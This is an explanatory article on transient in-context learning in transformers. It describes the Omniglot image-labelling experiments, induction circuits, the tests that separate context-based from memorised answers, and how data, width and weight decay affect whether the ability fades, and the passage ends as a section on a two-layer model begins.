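# Transient in-context learning: why transformers gain and then lose the ability to learn from context during training

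## In-context learning, in-weights learning and how tests tell them apart

Transient in-context learning occurs when a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learns early in training to answer from examples in its input, but this ability fades later in the same run. It fades even though the model's error on its training data keeps falling. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described the effect in small transformers trained to label images, and most later evidence also comes from small models on artificial tasks.

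In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples given in the input, without changing the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model needs ICL to translate an invented word whose translation is given in the input. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, rather than from examples in the input. A model needs only IWL to complete "the capital of France is". Both abilities come from training, which stores a procedure for using examples in the weights in the case of ICL and the answers in the case of IWL.

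Researchers once had to train models specifically for ICL, by reshuffling the labels from one training sequence to the next so that memorizing them wouldn't help. Then GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could learn from examples in its prompt even though nobody had designed its training for that, and people began to ask where the ability came from.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words or, in many experiments on transience, images and labels. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Much of this literature uses the description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which every position in the sequence has a residual stream. This stream is the running sum of the token's original vector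 and whatever the layers have added to it so far. Layers use the stream to pass results to one another, but it does no processing itself. Its width, the number of entries in the vector, limits how much it can carry.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, combines their vectors using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Earlier research suggested that models store much of their knowledge in these layers. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score for each possible output, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

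The training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the data. For these models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. A model that splits its probability evenly between two labels has a loss of about 0.69. If it gives the right label a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and at 99% it is 0.01. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the model gets every training answer right.

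L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so that training minimises

prediction loss + λ × (sum of all squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two sets of weights predict equally well, the smaller set now has the lower total. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, has a closely related effect.

### The induction circuit

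The best-understood mechanism for ICL is the induction circuit. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The basic induction circuit continues a sequence A B … A with B, and it needs two attention heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction circuits might account for most ICL in large language models.

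The first head is a previous-token head. At the position of B, it attends to the previous token, A, and copies A's information into B's residual stream. That stream now contains, in separate parts of the vector, the information that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

The second head, the induction head, acts at the second A. Like any attention head, it forms a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it can attend to, and it gives most weight to the positions whose keys match the query. It is an induction head because it takes its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. The key at B's position therefore encodes A, and B's own identity hardly affects the match. The query also encodes A, so the head attends to B. It then copies B by adding a vector that raises B's logit.

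The circuit works for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it counts as a procedure rather than a lookup table. It needs two layers because B's stream contains no record of the preceding token until the first layer has run. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which removes the need for a previous-token head. With that change, a one-layer model had the abrupt early improvement in ICL that ordinary one-layer models never show.

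For labelled images, A is a drawing and B is its label. The match usually has to be approximate, because the query (the final item, whose label the model must predict) tends to be a different drawing of the same character. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models do this kind of approximate matching too. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In the small attention-only models, they removed individual heads and saw ICL drop. But for the large models, most of the evidence is correlational: induction heads form in the same stretch of training in which ICL improves.

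In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace. In their experiments, just three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the context length.

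### Data that favour learning from context

A two-layer transformer can represent the circuit, but whether training produces it depends on the data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) established this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, with experiments that later work on transience copied. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every character is a class, and every drawing is an exemplar of its class. A training sequence had eight exemplar-label pairs as context, followed by a query. The older method reshuffled labels, but here each class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the class labels.

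Some of the sequences were bursty, meaning that their context contained labelled exemplars of the query's own class. The term comes from the study of natural data, where a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and then not at all in the next hundred. Each bursty context held three exemplars of the query's class and three of one other class, so that a model could not succeed by repeating the most frequent label. In the non-bursty sequences, the researchers drew the pairs at random, so the context usually didn't help.

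Chan and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of the two and changed one property at a time. A larger share of bursty sequences gave more ICL and less IWL. With the share fixed at 90%, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did a further increase to 12,800, which they made by rotating and mirroring the characters. Some characters look the same after rotation, which may have exaggerated this last increase. Variation within a class also favoured ICL. Models that saw a class as one unchanging image relied more on memory than models that saw it with added noise or in the handwriting of 20 people. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggested that harder generalisation hurts both strategies but hurts memorising more.

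In nearly all these runs, models that were better at one ability were worse at the other. The exception was training on data in which a few classes were very common and most were rare. When the frequency of a class was inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with words in natural languages, a single model could label the common classes from memory and still learn new ones from context. Recurrent networks with the same depth and width as the transformers never rose above chance on ICL at any learning rate tested.

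All of these runs stopped at 500,000 training steps. Chan and colleagues noticed that some models lost an early leaning towards ICL as training went on, but the clearest cases had many non-bursty sequences in their training data. A model cannot solve such sequences from context, so a drift towards memory was unsurprising. With the highest share of bursty sequences, ICL showed no sign of fading before the runs ended. These results did not challenge the assumption, which Singh and colleagues later called persistence, that once a model has acquired ICL, it will keep it as long as the training loss continues to fall. The assumption mattered in practice because developers were by then training small language models on far more data than the usual recipes advised, and were counting on the models to keep their useful abilities.

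### One example, four tests

Suppose that in training class X always has label 24 and class Y always has label 25. In the short bursty sequence X 24, Y 25, X, the right answer is then 24. A model that uses ICL finds the earlier X and copies the label next to it. A model that uses IWL ignores the context and recalls that X goes with 24. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) named a hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It also gives 24, by using stored associations to pick the right label from among those in the input.

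If every training sequence is like this one, you can't tell from training accuracy which strategy a model uses, because accuracy can stay at 100% while the model switches strategies. The loss doesn't help either, because it falls when the model becomes more confident, whichever strategy it is using. Researchers therefore build test sequences that never occur in training and on which the strategies give different answers. The table shows four of these sequences for X and Y. P and Q are two other classes, whose trained labels are 7 and 12.

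| Sequence | Context | Query | ICL gives | IWL gives | CIWL gives | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | X | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1/2 between the context labels |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | 24, which is not an option, so chance | chance | 1/2 |
| IWL test | P 7, Q 12 | X | chance or worse | 24 | chance or worse | 1 in the number of classes |
| Label-available test | P 24, Q 12 | X | chance | 24 | 24 | 1/2 |
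| Flipped-label test | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 | 24 | 1/2 |

The ICL test replaces the trained labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, so the stored link between X and 24 doesn't help. Scoring uses only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, because otherwise a model that repeated any label from the context would score above chance. Chan and colleagues mostly ran the test on characters held out of training, so the model could not have memorized the images either. The model has learned 0 and 1 as the labels of two other classes, which if anything makes the test harder.

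In the IWL test, neither the query's class nor its label appears in the context. Any trained label could be the answer, so chance accuracy is 1 in 1,600 for most of the 2022 experiments and 1 in 12,800 for the main 2025 ones. A model can beat chance only by using an association stored in its weights that works without any cue from the context.

The label-available test puts the right label back in the context, but next to the wrong class. This doesn't help ICL, since there is no earlier X to match. IWL and CIWL both succeed, so the IWL test is needed to separate them: a model that does well when 24 is somewhere in the context and fails when it is absent is using CIWL. The 2023 paper called this test "IWL-copy-available" and the 2025 paper called it the "CIWL evaluator". Copying a context label at random would succeed half the time with the two-pair contexts of 2025, which is the chance level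 given for that design, and about one time in eight with the eight pairs of the earlier design.

The flipped-label test swaps the two trained labels, so the context and the weights lead to different answers. An answer of 25 follows the context and an answer of 24 follows the weights. Only 25 counts as correct, so pure ICL scores 1 and either strategy that relies on stored labels scores 0. This makes the test the best single measure of which strategy dominates when a model has some of each. A score near one half is ambiguous because it can come from a model that balances the two evenly or from an untrained model that picks between the labels at random, so researchers read this test alongside the ICL and label-available tests.

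A model may also score low on the IWL test even though it has stored that X goes with 24. When all the training sequences are bursty, the right label is always somewhere in the context, so the model has had no training on sequences without it and may fail to produce 24 when the label is missing. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the models that scored high on this test had trained partly on non-bursty sequences, which have the same form as the test.

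## The first demonstration: image-labelling transformers trained for 50 million steps

The 2022 runs that most favoured ICL stopped after 500,000 training steps, with no sign of a decline. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same kind of data for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long, and ICL faded. According to Singh's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), they started from the 2022 study's code, so the two sets of runs are easy to compare.

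### The design

The training data came from 1,600 Omniglot characters with 20 drawings of each, for a total of 32,000 image-label pairs. Every training sequence used the bursty layout from 2022. Three of the eight labelled drawings came from the query's class, three from a single distractor class, and one each from two other classes. Each class again kept a fixed label, so the model could answer using either ICL or IWL.

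The transformer had 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. The researchers trained a small image-processing network alongside it to turn each drawing into a vector. Only the prediction for the query counted towards the loss. They used Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, on batches of 32 sequences, and by default did not penalise the size of the weights. They ran every experiment with two random seeds, which gave qualitatively similar results. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, but the researchers stopped some early once the decline was clear.

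The researchers tracked in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) during training with the tests from the 2022 study. Each ICL test sequence contained four drawings from each of two classes.

### Three curves

Accuracy on the ICL test rose early in training, peaked after step 500,000, where the earlier runs had ended, and then declined gradually. The researchers compared such curves by the height and timing of the peak and by how steeply accuracy fell afterwards.

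Accuracy on the IWL test rose very slowly throughout training, even though the model was labelling its training sequences with 100% accuracy. The test scores probably understate how much the model had memorised, because the correct label was always in the context during training but is never there in the IWL test.

The training loss fell throughout, including while ICL was fading, so the usual training measures gave no sign of the decline.

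The decline was surprising because the model could have answered every training sequence by reliably matching the query to the context, without memorising any labels, and it had already learned to do something close to that. The clearest 2022 cases of fading had many non-bursty sequences in their training data, but these runs had none.

The change also went in the opposite direction to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, switches to a solution that also works on new ones. Here the model moved away from ICL, which is arguably the more general strategy because it works when familiar characters get new labels.

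### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

One possible explanation for the loss of in-context learning is that the model saw the same data too many times. In ordinary overfitting, a model learns the particular examples in its training set, so its error keeps falling on those examples but rises on new ones from the same source.

But the model almost certainly never saw the same sequence twice. Singh and colleagues estimated the number of possible training sequences as

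1,600 × 1,599 × (1,598 × 1,597 / 2) × (8! / (3! × 3!)) × 20⁹ ≈ 1.87 × 10²⁷.

The factors are, in order, the number of choices for the query class, the distractor class, the two remaining classes, the order of the eight pairs, and the drawings for the nine images. A full run used 32 sequences at each of 50 million steps, or 1.6 × 10⁹ in total. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives this product as 6.4 × 10⁸, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The model was therefore trained on about one in a billion billion of the possible sequences. If the sequences were drawn at random, the chance of even one repeat was below one in a billion.

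The model had plenty of opportunity to memorise the image-label pairs, because by the end of a full run each drawing had been the query about 50,000 times and each class about a million times. The memorised labels are also right for every new sequence built in the same way, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, and the loss would also have fallen on a validation set of fresh sequences from the same source. Detecting the decline in in-context learning requires a test that breaks the fixed link between a character and its label.

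*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) goes further and calls transience an underfitting phenomenon. It considers models trained on a finite set of tasks, where memorising those tasks gives the lowest training loss. On this account, training heads towards the memorising solution from the start, and a rough early approximation of that solution happens to resemble the general one. The model generalises for a while because it hasn't yet fitted its training data closely enough to memorise the tasks.

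### Deeper models and other kinds of input

Width had a clearer effect than depth. Singh and colleagues varied the number of layers and found no consistent effect on when ICL peaked or how high. An 18-layer model had a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and accuracy fell at a similar rate across depths. With two seeds per setting, small differences between depths mean little, but ICL declined in every model they tried.

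To test whether the result depended on handwritten characters, the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its vocabulary, taken from the four sizes of the original LLaMA. They removed tokens for single bytes and many non-English characters, then grouped the remaining 29,612 by similarity. They kept 3,200 groups and took the five tokens furthest from the centre of each, to make the classes as varied as possible. Some classes are easy to interpret, such as one made up of different spellings of "flag". Another mixes Britain, England and Madrid with a word for Spanish and the French word for Spain, and others have no obvious theme. The researchers grouped the tokens twice for each LLaMA size, from different random starting points, which gave eight datasets.

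ICL faded in all eight datasets whenever it appeared, but it was harder to obtain, and with at least one initialisation of the transformer it never appeared. When it did appear, it peaked lower and sooner than with the drawings, and it faded faster. The researchers had expected lower peaks and steeper declines because these datasets had only 16,000 pairs, half as many as the Omniglot one. But the LLaMA vectors were also fixed from the start, whereas the image-processing network had to learn to represent the drawings during training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of fixed inputs.

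These experiments are also further from language than they may sound, because the model saw vectors paired with arbitrary labels, in the same format as before, rather than sentences. They mainly show that the effect doesn't depend on images or on a network that learns to process them.

Later researchers found transience in quite different tasks. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) reproduced it with points on a sphere. Five randomly placed points stood for five classes, and every other point took the label of the nearest one. The model saw 30 labelled points and had to label another. Training reused a limited number of these five-point arrangements, which the model could memorise, and the researchers tested ICL on new ones. The model memorised two arrangements almost at once. With 4, 8 or 16, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. In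 the run with 16, accuracy on the training arrangements kept improving while accuracy on new ones fell.

Two of that paper's three authors also worked on the 2023 study, but other groups have found the effect too. Nguyen and Reddy saw it in a one-layer transformer in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024). *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* (2024) examined it in models trained on mixtures of Markov chains, random sequences in which each item depends only on the one before. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it even in a one-layer model that never forms induction heads. Changes in induction heads therefore can't fully explain transience, although they may well explain it in the image-labelling models.

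### Stricter tests show the decline sooner

A model that would normally answer from memory can still do well on the standard ICL test if it has kept some ability to match drawings. This is because the test counts only 0 and 1 as answers, which rules out the labels stored in the weights. The flipped-label test avoids this problem by using context labels that conflict with the stored ones.

Singh and colleagues tried this test in shorter runs. To save time, they first processed the drawings with a fixed image network already trained on photographs. With 12,800 classes, accuracy on the flipped-label test rose above one half and then visibly declined. Accuracy on the standard ICL test did not decline in the same period, so someone using only that test would have concluded that ICL was stable.

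With 1,600 classes, as in the main experiment, the model followed the context on fewer than half of the flipped sequences even at its best. It improved for a while and then got worse. So ICL never fully replaced the stored labels in these runs. These results don't settle what happened in the main runs, where the image network learned during training, but they are a reason not to treat a high score on the standard test as proof that a model normally relies on its context.

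Accuracy on the label-available test began to rise sooner than accuracy on the IWL test, so having the right label in the context was helping the model. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to copy labels from the context, since the right label had always been there in training.

This result complicates the paper's description of the change as a move from ICL to IWL, because pure IWL doesn't need the label to be in the context. In 2025, Singh and colleagues revised that description after finding that a hybrid strategy, CIWL, replaced ICL in a smaller model. The 2023 finding that ICL fades still stands.

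### The imperfect-match hypothesis

Training ends up favouring memory even though both strategies can label every training sequence correctly. Singh and colleagues offered a guess at the reason, based on how attention works.

An attention head gives each position a score and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score and therefore above zero. Suppose the three matching drawings in a context each score 3 points higher than the other five. Together they get about 92% of the weight, and the other 8% goes to drawings of the wrong characters. With a lead of 5 points, their share is about 99%. Larger leads bring the share closer to 100% without reaching it.

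The head can still pick the right label every time, so accuracy doesn't suffer. But some of what it copies comes from the wrong labels, which may raise the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a right answer. A stored association doesn't depend on finding a match among the context drawings, and the researchers proposed that this small advantage pushes the model towards memory over a very long run.

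Softness alone doesn't set a firm limit on the loss, however, because later parts of the network could amplify a 92% share into a much more confident answer. But then an occasional bad match, perhaps between two unusual drawings of the same character, would produce a confident mistake, which would add heavily to the loss. The hypothesis is more convincing if this variation between drawings is part of the problem, along with the softmax.

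The 2023 experiments didn't test this idea. Two years later, Singh and colleagues made the matching context drawings identical to the query, and ICL persisted. Attention was still soft in those runs, which suggests that the loss of ICL is due more to variation between drawings than to soft attention alone.

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different Chan from the 2022 study) derived a related limit for a simplified predictor that averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. Because there is a cap on how sharply the predictor can tell inputs apart, its error can't fall below a certain floor if any label in the context is wrong for the query. But the predictor uses the average almost directly as its answer, with no later layers to amplify it. The researchers also said that their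 theory leaves open the case examined in 2023, in which both strategies can in principle do equally well. In some of their experiments on such cases, ICL persisted or coexisted with IWL, so ICL isn't always transient when a task allows both.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only why the model ends up relying on memory, not why it learns ICL first. In 2023, Singh and colleagues could only suggest that the early ICL might come from quirks of the training algorithm, or from small parts of the randomly initialised network that happened to be well suited to ICL.

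### The warning about small language models

The researchers saw a practical risk in overtraining, which means training small language models on more data than the usual recipes advise. Developers do this because a small model costs less to run and its loss still improves with extra training. If ICL can fade while the loss falls, overtraining could weaken an ability that users rely on, and do so too gradually for developers to notice.

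Singh and colleagues therefore advised developers to test ICL throughout training and to consider stopping early if ICL starts to decline. Many developers were already partly protected because they often tuned their models on tasks that require ICL. The stricter tests suggest that the choice of task matters, because a model can pass an easy ICL test for some time after it has begun to rely more on stored answers than on context.

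The evidence that language models might also lose in-context learning was indirect. The researchers didn't have the computing resources to run the experiment on a large language model, and nobody had reported the effect in one. They thought language itself might be delaying the loss, because text contains a very large number of different words, most of them rare. In their main experiment, by contrast, all 1,600 classes were equally common, and a full run gave the model about a million chances to memorise each one.

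## Data, model width and regularisation in the image-labelling experiments

If language delays the loss of ICL because it has so many different words, most of them rare, then image-labelling models should keep ICL for longer when their data have many classes, most of them rare. In 2023, Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the number of classes, the number of drawings per class and how common each class was. They also widened the model and penalised large weights. Some of these changes raised the peak of ICL, some slowed its decline, and a few prevented it from declining during the run. A model can also become better at ICL and then lose it faster.

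### More drawings and more classes

With the number of classes fixed at 1,600, the researchers raised the number of drawings per class from 10 to 15 and then to 20. Peak ICL accuracy rose each time, consistent with the 2022 finding that variation within a class favours ICL. But accuracy then fell more steeply, so there was no sign that the extra variation made ICL last.

Rankings like this are tentative because each setting had only two runs. If two settings don't really differ, there is still a one-in-six chance that both runs of the first will beat both runs of the second. Two runs are better evidence for large effects, such as ICL failing to appear at all, than for small differences in slope.

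More classes helped in both respects. With 12,800 classes, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually than with 1,600, although it still declined. But the larger dataset also had more image-label pairs, so Singh and colleagues compared two datasets with the same total:

12,800 classes × 20 drawings = 1,600 classes × 160 drawings = 256,000 pairs.

ICL again peaked higher and declined more gradually on the dataset with more classes, so the number of pairs can't explain the difference. The researchers also concluded that variation within a class helps only up to a point, because ICL did worse with 160 drawings per class.

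They suggested that more classes might help because each one appears less often. Over 50 million steps, each class is the query about a million times if there are 1,600 classes and 125,000 times if there are 12,800. A model with 1,600 classes reaches 125,000 queries per class after only 6.25 million steps. The decline might therefore be slower per training step but no slower per encounter with a class.

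The comparison may also have changed how hard it was to match drawings. Each character has 20 drawings in each of eight rotated and mirrored versions, or 160 images in total, so the larger classes probably mixed all eight orientations. If so, none of the three matching context drawings would have the same orientation as the query about two-thirds of the time. This would hurt ICL for a reason unrelated to the number of classes.

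The experiments with LLaMA token embeddings avoid this problem. The researchers also tried 1,600 classes of ten tokens, which make as many pairs as 3,200 classes of five. ICL was mild with 1,600 classes and strong only with 3,200.

In 2025, Singh and colleagues also varied the number of classes and the number of drawings per class, using a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Their main setting was 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. With 1,600 classes of 20 drawings, ICL still emerged and then faded, but the effect was smaller, and the model never followed the context on more than half of the flipped-label sequences. With 1,600 classes of five drawings, ICL didn't appear at all, and pure IWL grew somewhat stronger late in training. They suspected that with so few classes, the hybrid strategy, CIWL, forms too quickly for ICL to emerge.

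The researchers also repeated some of these runs with MLP layers. With 12,800 classes of five drawings each, ICL faded and later returned, so they didn't want to claim to know how the small models with MLPs would eventually behave if training continued.

In 2024, another group, Chan and colleagues, trained small transformers on artificial data with five common classes and between 5 and 495 rare ones, using five seeds. As they added rare classes, ICL became harder to obtain but faded only with larger training sets.

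Their Omniglot runs suggest that how often the model sees a class affects its ICL on that class. Twenty common characters supplied 90% of the queries and 1,603 rare ones supplied the rest. The model learned to label rare characters from context and later lost that ability, but it never showed ICL on the common ones. On average, it saw each rare character about 200 times in 100,000 steps, and each common one that many times within the first 200 steps. Chan and colleagues inferred that any ICL on the common characters would have disappeared almost immediately. They used three seeds, and 10% of their contexts contained no example of the query's class, so the model had to label those queries from memory.

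They also varied how noisy the inputs were. On the artificial data, enough noise stopped ICL from declining at every training-set size they tried, apparently because it made the classes hard to memorise. On Omniglot, ICL still faded under heavy noise, even though a model trained to rely on memory never became more accurate than one trained to rely on context. The researchers called this their most surprising case, since their theory predicts that ICL will fade only once relying on memory is as accurate as relying on context.

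### Common and rare classes

Singh and colleagues imitated the uneven word frequencies of natural language with a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of a class depends on its rank x, from the most common class to the rarest:

p(x) ∝ x^(−α).

The exponent α sets the amount of skew. At α = 0, all classes are equally likely. At α = 1, the tenth class is a tenth as common as the first, and at α = 2 it is a hundredth as common. The table shows what the formula implies for 1,600 classes and what happened to ICL.

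| α | Share of the most common class | Share of the top ten classes | Frequency of the rarest class | ICL in the 2023 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 1 in 1,600 | rises, then declines |
| 1 | 13% | 37% | 1 in about 12,700 | peaks much later, then declines slowly |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 1 in about 4.2 million | never appears |

At α = 1, all but the 200 or so most common classes appear less often than they would in a uniform distribution. The rarest class appears about as often as each class in the uniform dataset with 12,800 classes, so it makes sense that the two datasets produced similarly gentle declines. The late peak is harder to explain. The model may quickly memorise the common classes, leaving fewer queries on which ICL would improve its answers.

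At α = 2, that problem is much worse. A model that memorises only ten classes can answer 94% of the queries, so it gains little by learning anything else. Such a model also scores well on the IWL test, because the test queries come from the same skewed distribution.

Too much skew therefore prevents ICL, and a moderate amount only delays its loss. At α = 1, the 2022 models of Chan and colleagues showed both ICL and memory of the common classes, although their memory of the rare classes stayed at chance level. But those results came from steps 400,000 to 500,000, and the longer runs in 2023 suggest that whether a model has both abilities depends on when training stops.

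### Penalising large weights

As Singh and colleagues increased the strength of L2 regularisation, the decline in ICL became shallower, until ICL stayed level for the rest of the run. They described this as potentially eliminating transience, "at least on the timescales that we tested". ICL had also looked stable when the 2022 runs stopped, so it might still decline with longer training.

Models that kept ICL ended training with little or no IWL. At some penalty strengths, accuracy on the IWL test rose a little and then fell, so IWL was transient instead of ICL. Losing IWL is a serious drawback if the aim is a model that can both recall facts and learn from its prompt, as language models do. The only way Singh and colleagues found to get both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

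The penalised models may have stored associations despite their low scores on the IWL test, because a model that uses CIWL would also fail this test. The researchers used the label-available test only in a separate, shorter set of runs, so they could have missed CIWL in the penalised models.

They concluded that the ICL circuit has a lower norm than the IWL circuit, meaning that it can do its job with smaller weights. Suppose that each strategy, once learned, has a prediction loss L and a sum of squared weights N. With a penalty of strength λ, the ICL solution has the lower total when

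L(ICL) − L(IWL) < λ × [N(IWL) − N(ICL)].

Without a penalty, the right-hand side is zero, so even a tiny advantage in prediction favours memory. If memory lowers the loss by 0.001 and λ is 0.00001, the ICL solution has the lower total loss when its sum of squared weights is more than 100 lower. ICL plausibly needs smaller weights, because one matching procedure works for every class, whereas memory must store a link between each class and its label.

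But this is still an inference, because the researchers didn't measure the two circuits separately. The penalty also tends to limit confidence in general, because growing more confident in answers that are already right usually takes larger weights, and at some point these add more to the penalty than they take off the prediction loss. In the penalised runs, the total training loss, including the penalty, levelled off instead of continuing to fall. If the slow shift towards memory comes from small gains in confidence, as in the imperfect-match hypothesis, the penalty could stop it even if the two circuits had similar norms.

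The benefit disappeared when the penalty was stronger than 0.0001. ICL again rose and fell, but accuracy on the IWL test never rose above zero. The researchers concluded that the network was over-regularised. A strong enough penalty can add more to the loss than any useful circuit removes, so this decline doesn't mean that memory was replacing ICL.

The useful range of weight decay depends on the architecture and the optimiser, so 0.0001 isn't a general safety limit. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured which amounts of weight decay best help networks find general solutions. For a plain multilayer perceptron trained with stochastic gradient descent, the best values lay between 0.0005 and 0.001, and training collapsed at twice the best setting. A transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the loss, did best at 5.

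Grokking was also the reason Singh and colleagues tried regularisation. Earlier research suggested that regularisation helps models change from memorising to a general solution, so they reasoned that it might hold back the opposite change in the image-labelling models. In both cases, the general solution would incur a smaller penalty than memorising.

ICL might not need a penalty throughout training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested the timing of weight decay on transformers that could either memorise their training problems or find a rule that also worked on unfamiliar ones. The runs lasted 20,000 steps, and some used weight decay for only 5,000 of them, at four times the usual strength so that the total was the same. Weight decay throughout training gave 91% accuracy on unfamiliar problems, and 5,000-step windows starting between steps 2,500 and 12,500 did as well.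 Using it only for the last 5,000 steps gave 74%, and using it only for the first 5,000 gave 15%, the same as no weight decay. Nobody has reported the same experiment on the image-labelling models. The best window there could be quite different, because ICL appears first in those models.

### Wider models and competition for space

A model could learn to answer from memory (in-weights learning, IWL) and still be able to use its context (in-context learning, ICL). Singh and colleagues proposed that models lose ICL because the circuits for ICL and IWL compete for room in the residual stream, which had only 64 dimensions in the main runs.

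To use ICL, the model needs to record in this stream which drawing came before each label. To use IWL, it needs to represent the query's class in a form that later layers can turn into the right label. A 64-dimensional space has at most 64 directions at right angles to one another, so the model can't give each of 1,600 classes a separate one, and some of the information has to overlap. As the model stores more associations, they may interfere with the signals that ICL uses.

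If this is right, a wider stream should reduce the interference. Singh and colleagues widened the stream by increasing the embedding size, and found that ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually.

But wider models might be better at ICL with or without competition from IWL. To check this, the researchers trained models of different widths on data on which only one strategy would work. In the ICL-only runs, every training sequence had the form of the ICL test, so there were no fixed labels to memorise. In the IWL-only runs, every sequence had the form of the IWL test, so the context didn't help.

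Greater width consistently improved learning in the IWL-only runs, but not in the ICL-only runs. This is evidence against the idea that ICL lasts longer in wide models because width improves ICL itself. A simple race between the strategies does not easily explain the longer-lasting ICL either, since faster memorising should make ICL fade sooner. Less interference would explain why a wide model can memorise better and still keep ICL for longer.

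The controls don't show where the competition takes place. Widening a transformer's residual stream usually widens its attention heads and MLP layers too, so the extra capacity may have helped in those parts instead. The ICL-only task also used just two labels, and width could matter more when a model has to copy any of 1,600 labels.

Extra width doesn't always protect ICL. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* found that widening the MLP layers made models more likely to memorise their training tasks. The tasks were different, but the two results are compatible because a wider MLP layer gives a model more capacity for memorising, while a wider residual stream may also make it easier for the two strategies to coexist.

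### Penalising only part of the network

Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but held up much better when they applied it only to the MLP layers or only to the image network.

The MLP result fits the view that these layers store much of a model's knowledge. If weight decay makes it harder to store the link between a character and its label, memorisation is less likely to displace ICL. The image network can also contribute to memorisation by learning to produce vectors that make the trained classes easy to label.

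These runs are good evidence that the growth of memory causes the loss of ICL, since slowing one also slowed the other. They are weaker evidence that the two compete for space in the residual stream, because ICL would also last longer if memory took more time to become the better predictor. Penalising attention may itself harm ICL. In the simplified model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, ICL fades because of a penalty on the attention weights.

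Some evidence from a smaller model suggests that the ICL circuit itself changes rather than remaining intact but unused. Dragutinović and colleagues added an MLP layer to a single attention layer so that the model could memorise, and compared its weights at the peak of ICL with those at the end of training. The weights at the peak resembled a solution they had worked out by hand for classifying points from context, but the final weights did not. They found the final weights hard to interpret, partly because the MLP layer could be changing what the attention layer's output meant.

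Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* that reusing layers also helps a model keep ICL. They trained image-labelling transformers on a close copy of the 2023 task for 40 million steps, with four seeds and no weight decay. ICL again rose early and then gradually declined. They compared an ordinary 12-layer model with a looped model, which passed its input through the same four layers three times, and a grown model, which began with four layers and grew to 12 by copying some of them early in training. Both kept more ICL than the ordinary model but did worse on the IWL test.

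The looped model has weights for only a third as many layers as the ordinary model, so it may have less capacity to memorise. But the grown model ended up with as many weights as the ordinary one, and its copied layers could change independently. It still behaved much like the four-layer model it started from, so the final number of weights can't be the whole explanation.

Kapl and colleagues also trained models on sequences that only ICL could solve. All reached almost 100% accuracy within a million steps, but the looped, grown and four-layer models got there sooner than the ordinary 12-layer one. These designs made ICL easier to learn, which extra width did not do in the 2023 controls, so weaker competition from memory may be only part of the reason they kept ICL.

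## A two-layer transformer in which the loss was traced to the first layer

Experiments that vary the data or penalise the weights suggest that memory displaces in-context learning (ICL), but they don't show which parts of the network change. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the decline in a transformer small enough to analyse in detail, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. As ICL faded, the heads in layer 1 changed what they did. The induction heads in layer 2 changed little, and the strategy that replaced ICL kept using them.

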